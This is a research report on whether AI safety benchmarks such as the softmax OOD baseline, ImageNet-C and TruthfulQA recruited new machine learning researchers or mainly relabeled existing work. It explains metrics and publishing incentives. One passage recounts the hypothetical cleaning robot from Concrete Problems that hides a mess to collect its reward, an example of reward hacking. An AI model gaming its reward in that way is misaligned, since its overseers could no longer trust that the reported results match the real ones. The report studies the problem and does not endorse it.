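# Did Safety Benchmarks Draw Mainstream Machine Learning Researchers? The Evidence

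## The question, and the three kinds of benchmark it concerns

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed dataset or test with an agreed score, which researchers use to compare methods. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through accident, misuse or goals their designers never intended. Some safety researchers have turned their concerns into benchmarks so that progress can be measured. They did this partly in the hope that machine learning researchers, who already compete on benchmarks, would take up safety problems presented in the same form. This report is about whether they did.

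People built and chose such benchmarks partly to recruit researchers. *Devising ML Metrics*, a Center for AI Safety guide that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside drafted in 2022, calls them "crucial to capturing the attention of researchers". If they did not draw new people, one of the main arguments for preferring them to other kinds of safety work fails.

### How a paper uses a benchmark

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the basic recipe for a benchmark: split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, rank the models on the test set, and let the people who build them compete. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides this recipe into four parts: prediction tasks, standard datasets, metrics and a public leaderboard. It connects the recipe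 to what the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls the iron rule of machine learning, that whatever works counts as progress, as judged by benchmark results.

In a typical paper, researchers compare their new method's score on a benchmark with that of a baseline, meaning a simple or established method. If the new method does better, a reviewer can check the result at a glance, and the paper has a fair chance of being accepted at a conference.

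Researchers can follow this procedure without sharing the concern that led someone to build the benchmark. A benchmark-framed safety problem is a safety concern stated so that progress on it means a better score. People can work on it because they care about the concern or because they care about the score. This is why there is hope that such benchmarks will recruit newcomers, and why it is hard to tell afterwards whom a benchmark recruited.

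### Out-of-distribution detection

An image classifier trained on ten categories will assign any picture to one of them, even a picture of something else. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) gives an example in which a classifier labels such an image with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means getting a model to flag inputs unlike those in its training data.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a very simple detector that needs no extra training. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The detector takes the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a sign that the input may be misclassified or out of distribution. The probabilities themselves are poor guides, since random noise fed to a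 classifier of handwritten digits received an average top probability of 91%. But real digits usually received higher values than the noise did, and the detector relies only on this ordering.

Accuracy is a bad way to score such a detector, because if 95 inputs in 100 are ordinary, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen abnormal one.

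Suppose three ordinary images get top probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two abnormal ones get 0.70 and 0.50. The ordinary image has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs of one ordinary and one abnormal image. The exception is 0.60 against 0.70. The AUROC is therefore five sixths, or about 83%. Guessing at random gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

On this measure the baseline did well on some tasks and badly on others. It scored 95% at telling CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, from pictures of scenes. It scored 75% when the abnormal inputs were newsgroup posts on topics left out of training, and 61% when a system trained on newswire was used to detect words from weblogs. The paper also introduced a second detector, with an extra network component that learns to recognise distorted inputs, which raised the average on one speech task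 from 80% to 97%. It ended by asking other researchers to beat the baseline.

Other researchers tried to beat the softmax baseline, and *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects some of the published scores. A 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues reported 89.9 for the baseline and 93.9 for a newer method, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues reported 90.6 for the baseline and 92.7 for their own method on the same pair. The baseline's score differs between papers, presumably because each team trained its own classifier, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had explicitly allowed. The gains also depend on the data. In 2019, Shafaei and colleagues averaged over many pairs of datasets and got 72.6 for the baseline and 73.5 for the best of the alternatives listed.

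"Fixed dataset" fits this example only loosely because Hendrycks and Gimpel released no new collection of images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with making evaluation easy by reusing existing datasets. They also supplied a scoring rule and a baseline result for later methods to beat.

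### Robustness

Robustness is the ability to perform well when inputs are corrupted, shifted or chosen by an attacker. Much of the research concerns attackers, and in particular adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) covers unintended damage instead. An adversarial test measures a model's worst-case performance when changes to the input are kept small, whereas this benchmark measures average performance across common kinds of image corruption.

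Their dataset, ImageNet-C, starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection that researchers had long used to compare image classifiers. Software applies 15 types of corruption, including motion blur, snow, fog, sensor noise and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each, which produces 75 corrupted versions of the validation set.

Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates are not comparable across corruption types. A network's corruption error for one type is therefore the sum of its error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If a network's five error rates on snow add up to 3.2 and AlexNet's add up to 4.0, its corruption error for snow is 80%. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 types, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition.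 ResNet-50, a much stronger network, scored 76.7.

The error rate on clean photographs fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50, a cut of about 45%, while the corruption score fell by less than a quarter. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness relative to clean performance had hardly changed between the two models. That left researchers looking for a topic a lot of room to improve the score.

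The benchmark allows training on ImageNet and other data, but it discourages training on the 15 test corruptions and asks anyone who does to disclose it. Earlier work had found that a network tuned on one kind of blur did not cope with other kinds, so a good score from training on the test corruptions would be little evidence that a network could handle others.

### Truthfulness

A truthfulness dataset is a set of questions that tests whether a language model gives true answers or repeats common falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people would get wrong because of a popular misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, gave the true but uninformative answer "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered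 that you would have seven years of bad luck.

TruthfulQA argues that a model trained to imitate web text also learns the web's mistakes, and that a better imitator repeats them more reliably. It calls such answers imitative falsehoods. The results fitted this explanation, as the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size, at a time when larger models did better on most language tasks. The scores are low partly by design, though. The researchers tried their first questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them.

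Each model gets two scores. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score perfectly on truthfulness. Human judges therefore also mark whether each answer is informative. The best model in 2021 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions and answers both truthful and informative to 21%. A single human participant, who answered 250 questions with internet access, reached 94% and 87%. The gap between model and human was the benchmark's selling point, though these figures are now out of date.

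Judging answers by hand is slow, and Hendrycks and Woodside warn in their guide that relying on human judges keeps researchers away from a benchmark. Lin and colleagues therefore also provided a multiple-choice version and a smaller GPT-3 model fine-tuned to mark answers true or false. Its verdicts matched the human ones 90 to 96% of the time.

### How machine learning publishes

Most of the evidence on who took up these problems consists of papers, which machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences rather than in journals. The three large general conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Volunteer reviewers read each submission, and most are not accepted. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions and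 5,355 accepted papers (27.4%). NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions and 5,290 accepted papers for its main track (24.5%).

The conferences have also grown fast. The three together accepted 3,669 papers in 2020 and 12,319 in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of what counts as safety research. A topic could have tripled its output over those years and still made up a smaller share of accepted papers.

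The counts also include papers from arXiv and from workshops. arXiv is a server where authors post papers without peer review, often months before a conference decides on them. Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues describe them in the call for NeurIPS 2026 workshops as an informal place to discuss work in progress. Many are non-archival, meaning that their papers do not count as formal publications. The NeuroAI Workshop at NeurIPS 2024 invited authors to send short versions of papers they were submitting to the main conference at the same time. One project can therefore appear in the counts three times, as a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper.

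Doctoral students need accepted papers within a few years, and this affects which topics they choose. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), state-of-the-art performance is a key factor in peer review. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) notes that good results from a well-known method are hard to publish because reviewers reward novelty. A new method with a higher score meets both demands, and a topic with a benchmark gives researchers a ready way to show such a result. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history based on interviews and computational analysis, Koch and Peterson argue that the field's reorganisation around benchmarks hindered work on explainability and ethical harms. If they are right, safety problems without benchmarks are at a disadvantage, which is a reason to create benchmarks for them.

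The official rules are milder. ICLR tells its reviewers that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not by itself grounds for rejection. But reviewers may not always follow that advice, and students choose topics based on what they expect reviewers to do.

### One career, counted two ways

In this report, a mainstream machine learning researcher is someone who publishes at the general machine learning conferences and had no earlier ties to AI safety organisations, funders or writing. Entry means starting on a safety problem, either after working on something else or as a first research topic. Relabeling means starting to describe or count work as safety work when it already existed or would have been done anyway.

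Both depend on a paper being labelled as AI safety, either by its own statement or by a classifier. *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's worldwide count of safety research, notes that AI safety has no single authoritative definition and uses a very broad one. Other studies rely partly on who wrote a paper. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), for example, draws some of its safety papers from a list of 35 labs and selected authors. The three example papers also differ in how they mention safety. Hendrycks and Gimpel name AI safety in one sentence of their introduction, next to a case about medical diagnosis. Hendrycks and Dietterich write of "safety-critical applications", and Lin and colleagues open with the deception and misuse that false statements make possible. A later roadmap, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and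 colleagues, 2021), grouped robustness, anomaly detection and truthful outputs together under safety.

Ana is an invented researcher. In 2016 she publishes an ICML paper on making a classifier's stated probabilities match its real error rate. In 2018 she publishes a new OOD detector that beats the softmax baseline by four points, and she motivates it with medical scans. In 2022 she publishes an improved version, and this time her first paragraph cites the 2021 roadmap and calls the problem one of AI safety.

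Ana could count as a case of entry, because she had no tie to the safety community, moved from another topic to a problem that a safety-minded paper had named and measured, and stayed. She could also count as a case of relabeling. On that reading, her subject was always when to trust a classifier's confidence, the baseline gave her a convenient test for work already under way, and only a paragraph of motivation changed in 2022. Both accounts fit the same three papers. Choosing between them would require knowing what Ana would have worked on in 2018 if nobody had published the baseline.

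The date of her arrival also depends on the method of counting. She arrived in 2018 if we count users of the benchmark, and in 2022 if we count papers that call themselves safety research. If we go by a list of safety labs, she may not be counted at all unless she later takes a job at one of them.

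## Three explanations, and what each one predicts

Safety research takes up more room at machine learning conferences than it used to. Ana's career fits two explanations for this: attraction, in which a benchmark draws people in, and relabeling. A third possibility is that other causes, such as the spread of language models, company demand, funding and public concern, raised interest in every safety topic. In that case, people like her would have arrived even without a benchmark.

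### Attraction

"Metrics drive the ML field", Hendrycks and Woodside write in the Center for AI Safety guide, and they infer that anyone who wants to make a new subfield popular must define its metrics. They argued this at greater length in 2022, as part of an approach they called pragmatic AI safety. They pointed out that machine learning researchers had a good record of improving whatever they could measure, from protein folding to poker, while mathematical theory had given them little help with deep learning. Much safety work at the time was theoretical, and Hendrycks and Woodside doubted that it could absorb many new people. They thought that if someone restated safety problems as metrics, machine learning researchers could work on those too.

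The argument starts with someone turning a vague worry into a number. A researcher who hears only that models behave badly on unfamiliar inputs does not know what to do next, but one who knows that a simple detector scores 75% on a task can try to beat it. The number makes small gains visible, so a method that reaches 78% gives the researcher a result to publish, and students who need publishable topics then join. Hendrycks and Woodside estimate that the median doctoral student at a leading university publishes two lead-author papers at top conferences in five or six years, so a student who picks a topic that yields nothing loses a large part of a degree.

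They also had a reason to care more about recruits than about the methods those recruits would invent. New machine learning techniques regularly make older ones obsolete. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s, they argued, could hardly have devised a technique that still mattered in 2022, but could have built a dataset or trained students who later became professors and trained others. On this reasoning, the benefit of a benchmark depends heavily on whether the people it draws in stay.

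Hendrycks and Woodside list qualities that a benchmark needs, including ease of use, low cost, a connection to a real problem, resistance to gaming and room for better methods, and they treat these as multiplying together. Suppose a benchmark is rated from 0 to 1 on six such qualities and gets 1 on five of them and 0.1 on the sixth. Its average is 0.85, but its product is 0.1. If impact follows the product, one serious flaw is enough to keep a benchmark from having much impact. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that other researchers already use, so popular benchmarks become more popular.

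Much of their detailed advice concerns the score. They say a test should be large enough to detect a 1% improvement reliably, which in their experience takes at least a few thousand examples. TruthfulQA has 817 questions. If a model would answer 58% of all such questions truthfully, its score on a random set of 817 will typically be off by about 1.7 percentage points by chance, so a one-point gain is hard to distinguish from luck. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the noise, but usually not enough to make a one-point gain convincing. The same calculation for a single corrupted copy of ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 photographs, gives about 0.2 points.

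The guide also recommends a metric that the field already uses, with a known floor and ceiling, and a single overall score, since some researchers don't want to report eight separate ones. Scores should start low, because people who see 90% assume that little remains to be done. The paper that introduces the benchmark should include a trivial baseline and a modified method that beats it, to show that progress is possible. Good software also matters, and the benchmark should stay within one specialism because few people have the skills for a test that combines vision, language and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

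The OOD baseline and ImageNet-C meet most of these conditions. TruthfulQA meets fewer because it is small and its main evaluation needed human judges. Duan, who has written on benchmarks as a tool of AI governance, adds that companies used TruthfulQA in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. If attraction works as Hendrycks and Woodside describe, TruthfulQA should have drawn fewer competing methods than the other two, after allowing for the level of interest in each subject.

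Testing the account this way has a weakness. Hendrycks helped build both the OOD baseline and ImageNet-C, and he and Woodside drafted the guide after both had become well known, so they may have drawn the conditions partly from these successes. If so, it is no surprise that the successes meet them. A fairer test would use benchmarks built after 2022 and include the failures. Duan gives SafeLife, a test for reinforcement learning agents, as a safety benchmark that received few submissions. But it is hard to refute the account with a failure, because on this account most benchmarks fail and one flaw can explain any failure.

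Duan's own argument in *Race to the Top* is about careers. She lists, among the benefits of safety benchmarks, "professional incentives for researchers - especially Chinese researchers" to work on problems relevant to the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people can. In her account, most researchers compete on established problems for prestige and promotion. Designing a new task is risky for them, particularly for junior people, so somebody else has to supply it. Once the task exists, researchers in different countries can easily compete for the best score, and a technical contest lets Chinese and Western researchers work together without having to agree about politics.

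*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a 2023 forum post, describes altruistic appeals as doomed to fail in China, but many students and recently laid-off researchers as eager to get in early on the "next big thing". This one observer's impression supports Duan's point that careers matter more than moral persuasion, but it does not show that benchmarks made safety look like a good career.

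Chinese institutions also appear to use the benchmarks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do the work of government AI safety institutes, notes that the OpenCompass evaluation platform of the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab includes TruthfulQA and Adversarial GLUE, which measures how well language models resist attacks. But an engineer can run a model through an existing test without taking up safety research, so inclusion on a platform is weak evidence of entry into the field. ETO's *ai safety*, a page of statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that the number of safety articles with at least one author at a Chinese organisation grew 365% between 2019 and 2024, against 66% for the United States. Duan would hope to see such growth, but it would also appear if Chinese AI research of every kind had grown quickly, so the relevant comparison is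 with Chinese work on other AI topics.

A reader who replied to the 2022 argument doubted its last steps, writing that safety can attract attention but that attention alone does not lead to progress or even to more hours of work. For example, a researcher can cite ImageNet-C in an introduction without working on robustness. Even a student who spends a year raising a benchmark score may not make any system safer.

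The attraction account holds up fairly well against the objection about hours, because researchers often respond to a benchmark by writing a paper that tries to beat it, and such papers take months. Citation totals alone still cannot confirm attraction, since they count a researcher who spent a year on the problem the same as one who mentioned it in passing. The objection about progress is harder to answer, because it depends on whether a higher score means a safer system, which a head count of researchers cannot show.

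The same reader complained that the argument seemed to imply that technical researchers could make significant progress on safety without really changing what they were doing. For Hendrycks and Woodside this was close to the selling point, since it is easier to recruit people who can keep their skills and habits. But perhaps many researchers then carried on with the same work.

### Relabeling

People who favour the relabeling explanation think most of the researchers were already doing this work. Either they started calling it safety research, or whoever counted the papers used a rule that classified old topics as safety topics. Both would make long-standing researchers look like recruits.

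Hendrycks and Woodside reported in 2022 that "safety" was an unwelcome word among machine learning researchers, but that it was becoming more acceptable through its association with uncertainty, adversarial robustness and reliability, which the field respected. They were describing progress for safety, but their account also implies that those topics were respected in their own right and that safety was benefiting from the association. Once safety had money and prestige, robustness researchers had a reason to present their work as safety research, and rewriting a paper's first paragraph to do so takes almost no effort.

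Some people in the safety community predicted this and called it safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. In 2022 Hendrycks and colleagues introduced a questionnaire that asks authors to explain how their paper reduces the risk of AI destroying humanity. One critic read a completed questionnaire for a paper on forecasting and concluded that, at that level of abstraction, almost any AI paper could claim to help. If such forms became common, the critic expected many researchers to talk about safety without having anything to say about it. A colleague of Hendrycks replied that a written claim is at least open to challenge, while authors can tell funders anything in conversation, but agreed that there was already a clear trend of presenting work on general capability as safety work.

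Benchmarks can make such presentation easier. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. The researchers combined 26 chat models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score per model. They did this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

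MT-Bench, which people use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, higher than the 67.5% average correlation among ordinary capability tests. A company can therefore raise such a "safety" score simply by training a larger model. TruthfulQA also tracked capability closely among the models tested, although larger models had done worse on it in 2021.

Hendrycks co-wrote the paper, so the best-known advocate of safety benchmarks accepts that some of them let ordinary progress pass for safety work. He and his co-authors recommend that researchers keep building benchmarks but report how closely each one tracks capability. The finding shows that relabeling ordinary work as safety work is easy, but not how often it happened, because the correlations are between models' scores and don't measure what the researchers had been doing before.

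Counting rules can produce the same appearance even if authors don't change what they write. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller describe the safety community as having long emphasised robustness, distributional shift (a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on), alignment and existential risk. According to *Whose Safety?*, Roytburg and Miller include robustness and explainability in their safety class. *Whose Safety?* uses a narrower class, built around misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and puts robustness and uncertainty in narrow models into a separate category, reliability.

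A paper like ImageNet-C would therefore count as safety research in one study but not in the other. The narrow rule misses any researchers who were drawn into safety by OOD detection and corruption robustness, because it excludes papers on those topics. The broad rule counts everyone who worked on those topics for other reasons as a safety researcher.

Rules that depend on how authors describe their work can also mistake a change in wording for growth in research. Imagine that 100 robustness papers appeared in one year and 10 mentioned safety in the abstract. Five years later, 300 appear and 150 mention it. Someone who counts abstracts will report 15 times as much safety research on robustness, although the number of robustness papers only tripled.

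The difficulty remains even with careful classifiers. *Whose Safety?* used a language model to judge whether the safety concern in each candidate paper was a side note, a goal equal to others or the main goal, and dropped the papers where it was a side note. A second model agreed with the first on which papers to keep 85% of the time. But both models kept most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.46. Another measure, designed for such lopsided cases, gave 0.79, and a human reader sided with the study's model in 29 of 34 disagreements. The labels are therefore usable, but they are least certain at the boundary between a side note and a real goal, where relabeled papers would fall.

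Relabeling does not easily explain researchers whose first paper is on a safety benchmark, since they have no earlier work to rename. Its defenders can reply that students take topics from their supervisors, and that a new student in an old robustness group is continuing the group's work.

Renaming may also change what people do next. After Ana calls her subject AI safety, she may go to a safety workshop, read different papers and take on a student who came because of the label. Duan made a related suggestion in a comment under *Race to the Top*, saying that the line between ethical and safety concerns is blurry and that placing AI safety within the wider discussion of "responsible AI" could mobilise more talent. Some people will count as safety researchers only because the definition was widened, while others may start new work because it now includes them.

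### Other causes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and language models soon had millions of users. On this explanation, researchers would have become interested in what such systems might do wrong without any benchmark. *Whose Safety?* places the sharpest rise in safety papers between 2023 and 2024, and connects it with accounts that date safety's rise as an institution to 2023. A benchmark from 2016 or 2019 does not easily explain a rise that came so much later.

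Companies that sell language models need them to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests and avoid embarrassing mistakes. They would pay for research on these problems whatever the state of the benchmarks, and they hire the people who do it. The MT-Bench result is relevant again here. Ren and colleagues argue that current tests treat alignment with human preferences as largely a matter of being a more capable assistant. If that is what alignment is, companies have commercial reasons to fund it, and researchers may enter the safety count because companies need this work for their products.

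Funding works in a similar way. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that students usually work on their adviser's topics, that those are usually the topics the adviser has grants for, and that government agencies supply most academic research money. This fits poorly with the attraction account, in which a student picks a topic with a score to beat. The student may have had little choice, and the question would then be why the adviser applied for that grant.

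Cost may also have played a part. OOD detection on small images is cheap, so as language models became more expensive to train, some academics may have moved to it, or stayed with it, because they could afford the experiments. Hendrycks and Woodside observed that academics prefer areas where a good idea can still improve results, because they cannot match companies on scale, and that this helps keep computer vision large. Low cost is also one of the guide's conditions for a successful benchmark, so it would be hard to tell whether the benchmark attracted these researchers or the expense of other work pushed them toward it.

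Some benchmarks may be results of the growing interest in safety rather than causes of it. *Whose Safety?* argues that the leading developers' safety frameworks, in which each company sets out which dangers would make it act, determine which evaluations get built, and that evaluations then shape which research can be funded and published. Duan concedes that a benchmark does most for a field when a group of researchers already thinks the problem important and has only anecdotes to work with, and that a benchmark will not by itself convince anyone that its subject matters. In that case, a benchmark would appear when interest was already forming, and much of the growth after its release would be due to whatever had created that interest.

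This explanation does not account well for any growth in OOD detection or robustness before chatbots became popular, and the next two sections examine how much there was. Public concern also doesn't match the topics well. Control of uncooperative models, deception by models, dangerous-capability tests and biological weapons are prominent in public debate, yet they account for only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?*. A defender could answer that such work needs access to the most capable models and often appears in company reports, which conference counts leave out. That is plausible, but it narrows the claim to say that concern increased work only on the topics academics could study, and benchmarks are part of what makes a topic possible to study.

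### What the explanations predict

Each explanation can be partly true, and more than one can apply to the same person. Suppose 100 people start work on a safety problem, 60 of whom would not have come without the benchmark and 70 of whom would not have come without the demand that language models created. At least 30 people must have needed both. There is no correct way to divide them between the two causes, so a question such as "what percentage of the growth was due to benchmarks?" may have no single answer even with perfect information. It still makes sense to ask how many people would have been missing without the benchmark, which in this example is 60.

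Relabeling can occur alongside the other explanations, because a field can gain newcomers while researchers already in it start calling their work safety. A growing count of safety papers would then include both groups, who could be told apart only by their publication histories.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main one. Some rows distinguish the explanations better than others. Timing works well for OOD detection, whose baseline came years before the public concern, but badly for a benchmark released in 2023, when everything was rising at once. Authors' earlier work is the best evidence on relabeling, but it cannot separate attraction from other causes, since both would bring in people from elsewhere. To separate those two, it is more useful to compare safety topics that have benchmarks with similar topics that don't. Interpretability, the attempt to work out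 what happens inside a model, is a natural choice for a topic without one because for much of this period it had no agreed score comparable to ImageNet-C's.

Whether researchers stay after their first paper is harder to interpret. If benchmarks attracted researchers in the way Hendrycks and Woodside hoped, they would stay. But a benchmark could also draw in researchers who raise the score once and move on, which would still be entry, though Hendrycks and Woodside would value it much less.

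| | Attraction | Relabeling | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of growth | Work on each topic speeds up within a year or two of its benchmark, so topics take off at different dates | The amount of work follows its old trend, while papers that mention safety jump when the word becomes popular or the counting rule widens | Safety topics rise together, around outside events such as the spread of chatbots after 2022 |
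| Benchmarked against unbenchmarked topics | Benchmarked topics grow faster than similar ones without a score, especially where the benchmark is cheap, clear and far from solved | Apparent growth is largest where there was a big older literature to rename, with or without a benchmark | Both kinds grow at similar rates, and the differences follow commercial use, funding and the cost of experiments |
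| Authors' earlier work | Unrelated topics, or no earlier papers, and no ties to safety organisations | The same problem or a close neighbour under another name, such as calibration or anomaly detection | A mixture, with many people coming from language modelling and more of them holding company posts or new grants |
| Citations | Many citing papers report a score on the benchmark and make its problem their main subject | Citing papers use the benchmark as one test among several, or mention it in a newly written introduction | Citations rise and fall with the whole topic, and papers on popular models gain at least as many |
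| Staying after the first paper | A good share of newcomers publish on the problem again, including after the easy gains have gone | Authors stay with their old subject, and the safety wording comes and goes with fashion | Authors stay while the jobs and grants last, and move to other safety topics as demand moves |

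## What existed before the safety label

If relabeling is the main explanation, research on safety topics should predate the label "safety" and look much the same before and after people began to use it. This is true of some benchmarked topics but not others. A problem counts as renamed here if researchers were already studying it in nearly the same form, as extended if someone added a new test, scope or purpose to older research, and as newly created if nobody had measured it before. The borders between these categories are a matter of judgement.

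### Two texts that applied the label

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was one of two texts that did much to establish the safety label. It defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design, and noted that preventing them is often called AI safety in public discussion. It listed five problems, illustrated by an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might break a vase while hurrying, or cover up a mess to get its reward for a clean room. Its owners might be unable to check all its work. It might also try something dangerous while learning, or behave badly in a building unlike the one it trained in.

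*Concrete Problems* was partly a survey. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes it as a sorting of 170 existing papers. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged a sizable body of earlier work on distributional shift and on safe exploration, which they called arguably the most studied of their five problems. They found much less on side effects and reward hacking, so they mainly tried to define those problems. They also argued that people could discuss accidents productively without bringing up superintelligence, so a researcher with no interest in the long-term future could accept the safety label.

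The second text is the 2021 roadmap *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues defined safety research as machine learning research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term and rare risks. That definition can cover much ordinary work. In a 2022 forum post, Hendrycks and Woodside explained that the roadmap's academic audience would largely not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The roadmap therefore made it easy for researchers to call their existing work safety research. But someone trying to recruit newcomers would have written it the same way, so its wording does not favour relabelling over recruitment as an explanation, or the reverse.

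The table gives the dates. Robustness has two rows because deliberate attacks and accidental damage to images have different histories.

| Problem | Earlier research | First benchmark | First prominent text to call it safety | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Outlier tests (1969), novelty detection (1994) | Softmax baseline (October 2016) | *Concrete Problems* (June 2016) | Extended |
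| Adversarial examples | Evasion of spam filters (2004) | No single one, but attack tests on digits and PDF malware by 2013 | *Unsolved Problems* (2021) or slightly earlier | Renamed |
| Image corruptions | Tests of speech recognition in noise (2000) | ImageNet-C (2019) | *Concrete Problems* (2016), as a kind of changed surroundings | Extended |
| Truthfulness | Question-answering and fact-checking datasets (2016 to 2018) | TruthfulQA (2021) | *Unsolved Problems* (2021) | Newly created, with low confidence |

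### OOD detection

Statisticians wanted to detect unusual data long before they had neural networks. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* traces anomaly detection to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "deviate markedly" from the others. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) traces the origins of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to Bishop's 1994 work on novelty detection and a 2001 method by Schölkopf and colleagues. Both approaches learn what ordinary data look like and flag data that differ.

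The closest relative of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is open-set recognition, in which a classifier must sort inputs into known classes and reject inputs from classes it has never seen. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, conclude that the two are "tackling the same problem" and differ mainly in how researchers build the tests. Open-set researchers typically split one dataset, for example by training on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and treating 6 to 9 as unknown. OOD researchers train on all of one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and take the unknown images from another, such as photographs of house numbers.

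The softmax baseline sometimes crossed this line. In the newsgroup task on which it scored 75%, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 discussion topics and held out the other five, which is the open-set design. Yet they described detection as "underexplored" and cited no papers on novelty detection or open-set recognition, though they did cite work from 1997 and 2010 on confidence measures in speech recognition. They seem to have come to the problem by asking when to trust a classifier's confidence, not by renaming novelty detection.

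Other researchers were also working on recognising unfamiliar inputs by 2016. The *Unified Survey* lists OpenMax, an open-set method for neural network classifiers, among the papers of a computer vision conference that year. The survey, which Hendrycks co-wrote, concludes that the related fields had worked independently and had not learned from each other. One of its examples is showing a detector some unrelated images during training so that it gets better at recognising unfamiliar ones. OOD researchers call this outlier exposure, others had called it background modelling, and it closely resembles a form of anomaly detection that uses a few labelled examples, but each community treated the idea as new.

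The safety label came four months before the baseline, in June 2016, when Amodei and colleagues asked for systems that can detect when they are performing badly on unfamiliar data. They pointed to existing work on detecting changes and anomalies, and said that reviewing all the relevant research would take a separate paper. They also proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented speech, and suggested similar experiments in sentiment analysis and computer vision.

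Hendrycks and Gimpel ran tests in all three areas. Their speech tests added airport noise, car noise and background chatter to clean recordings. They cited *Concrete Problems* when they wrote that knowing when a model is wrong is "of great concern to AI Safety". The overlap in tasks is close enough to make some influence likely, though the citation does not prove that they took their tasks from that paper. Their baseline did less than Amodei and colleagues had asked for, since it relies on the ordering of the confidences and not on their accuracy.

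The 2016 paper gave an old problem a new name, a shared set of tasks and a score to beat, so it does not fit the simplest version of relabeling, in which an old benchmark later acquires a safety label. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) appeared eight months later and described a method called ODIN. It divides a network's raw scores by a large constant before the softmax and slightly alters the input, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The paper treats the 2016 baseline as the state of the art and reports beating it by a large margin. It gives a practical reason for the work, which is that in deployment there is "very little control over the testing data distribution".

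Relabeling did happen later, though from one technical name to another. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) listed papers at leading venues up to June 2024 that used vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. They found 13 on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and none on open-set recognition. OOD researchers had adopted the open-set way of building tests, and the boundary between the two fields had, in their words, "effectively disappeared". A count of papers by the phrase "out-of-distribution" will therefore include some research that would earlier have been called "open-set", and this relabeling will look like growth.

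The meaning of the term also changed. The 2016 problem was about inputs unlike the training data. With these models, an image counts as out of distribution if it matches none of the class names the user supplies, even if the model saw thousands of similar images in training.

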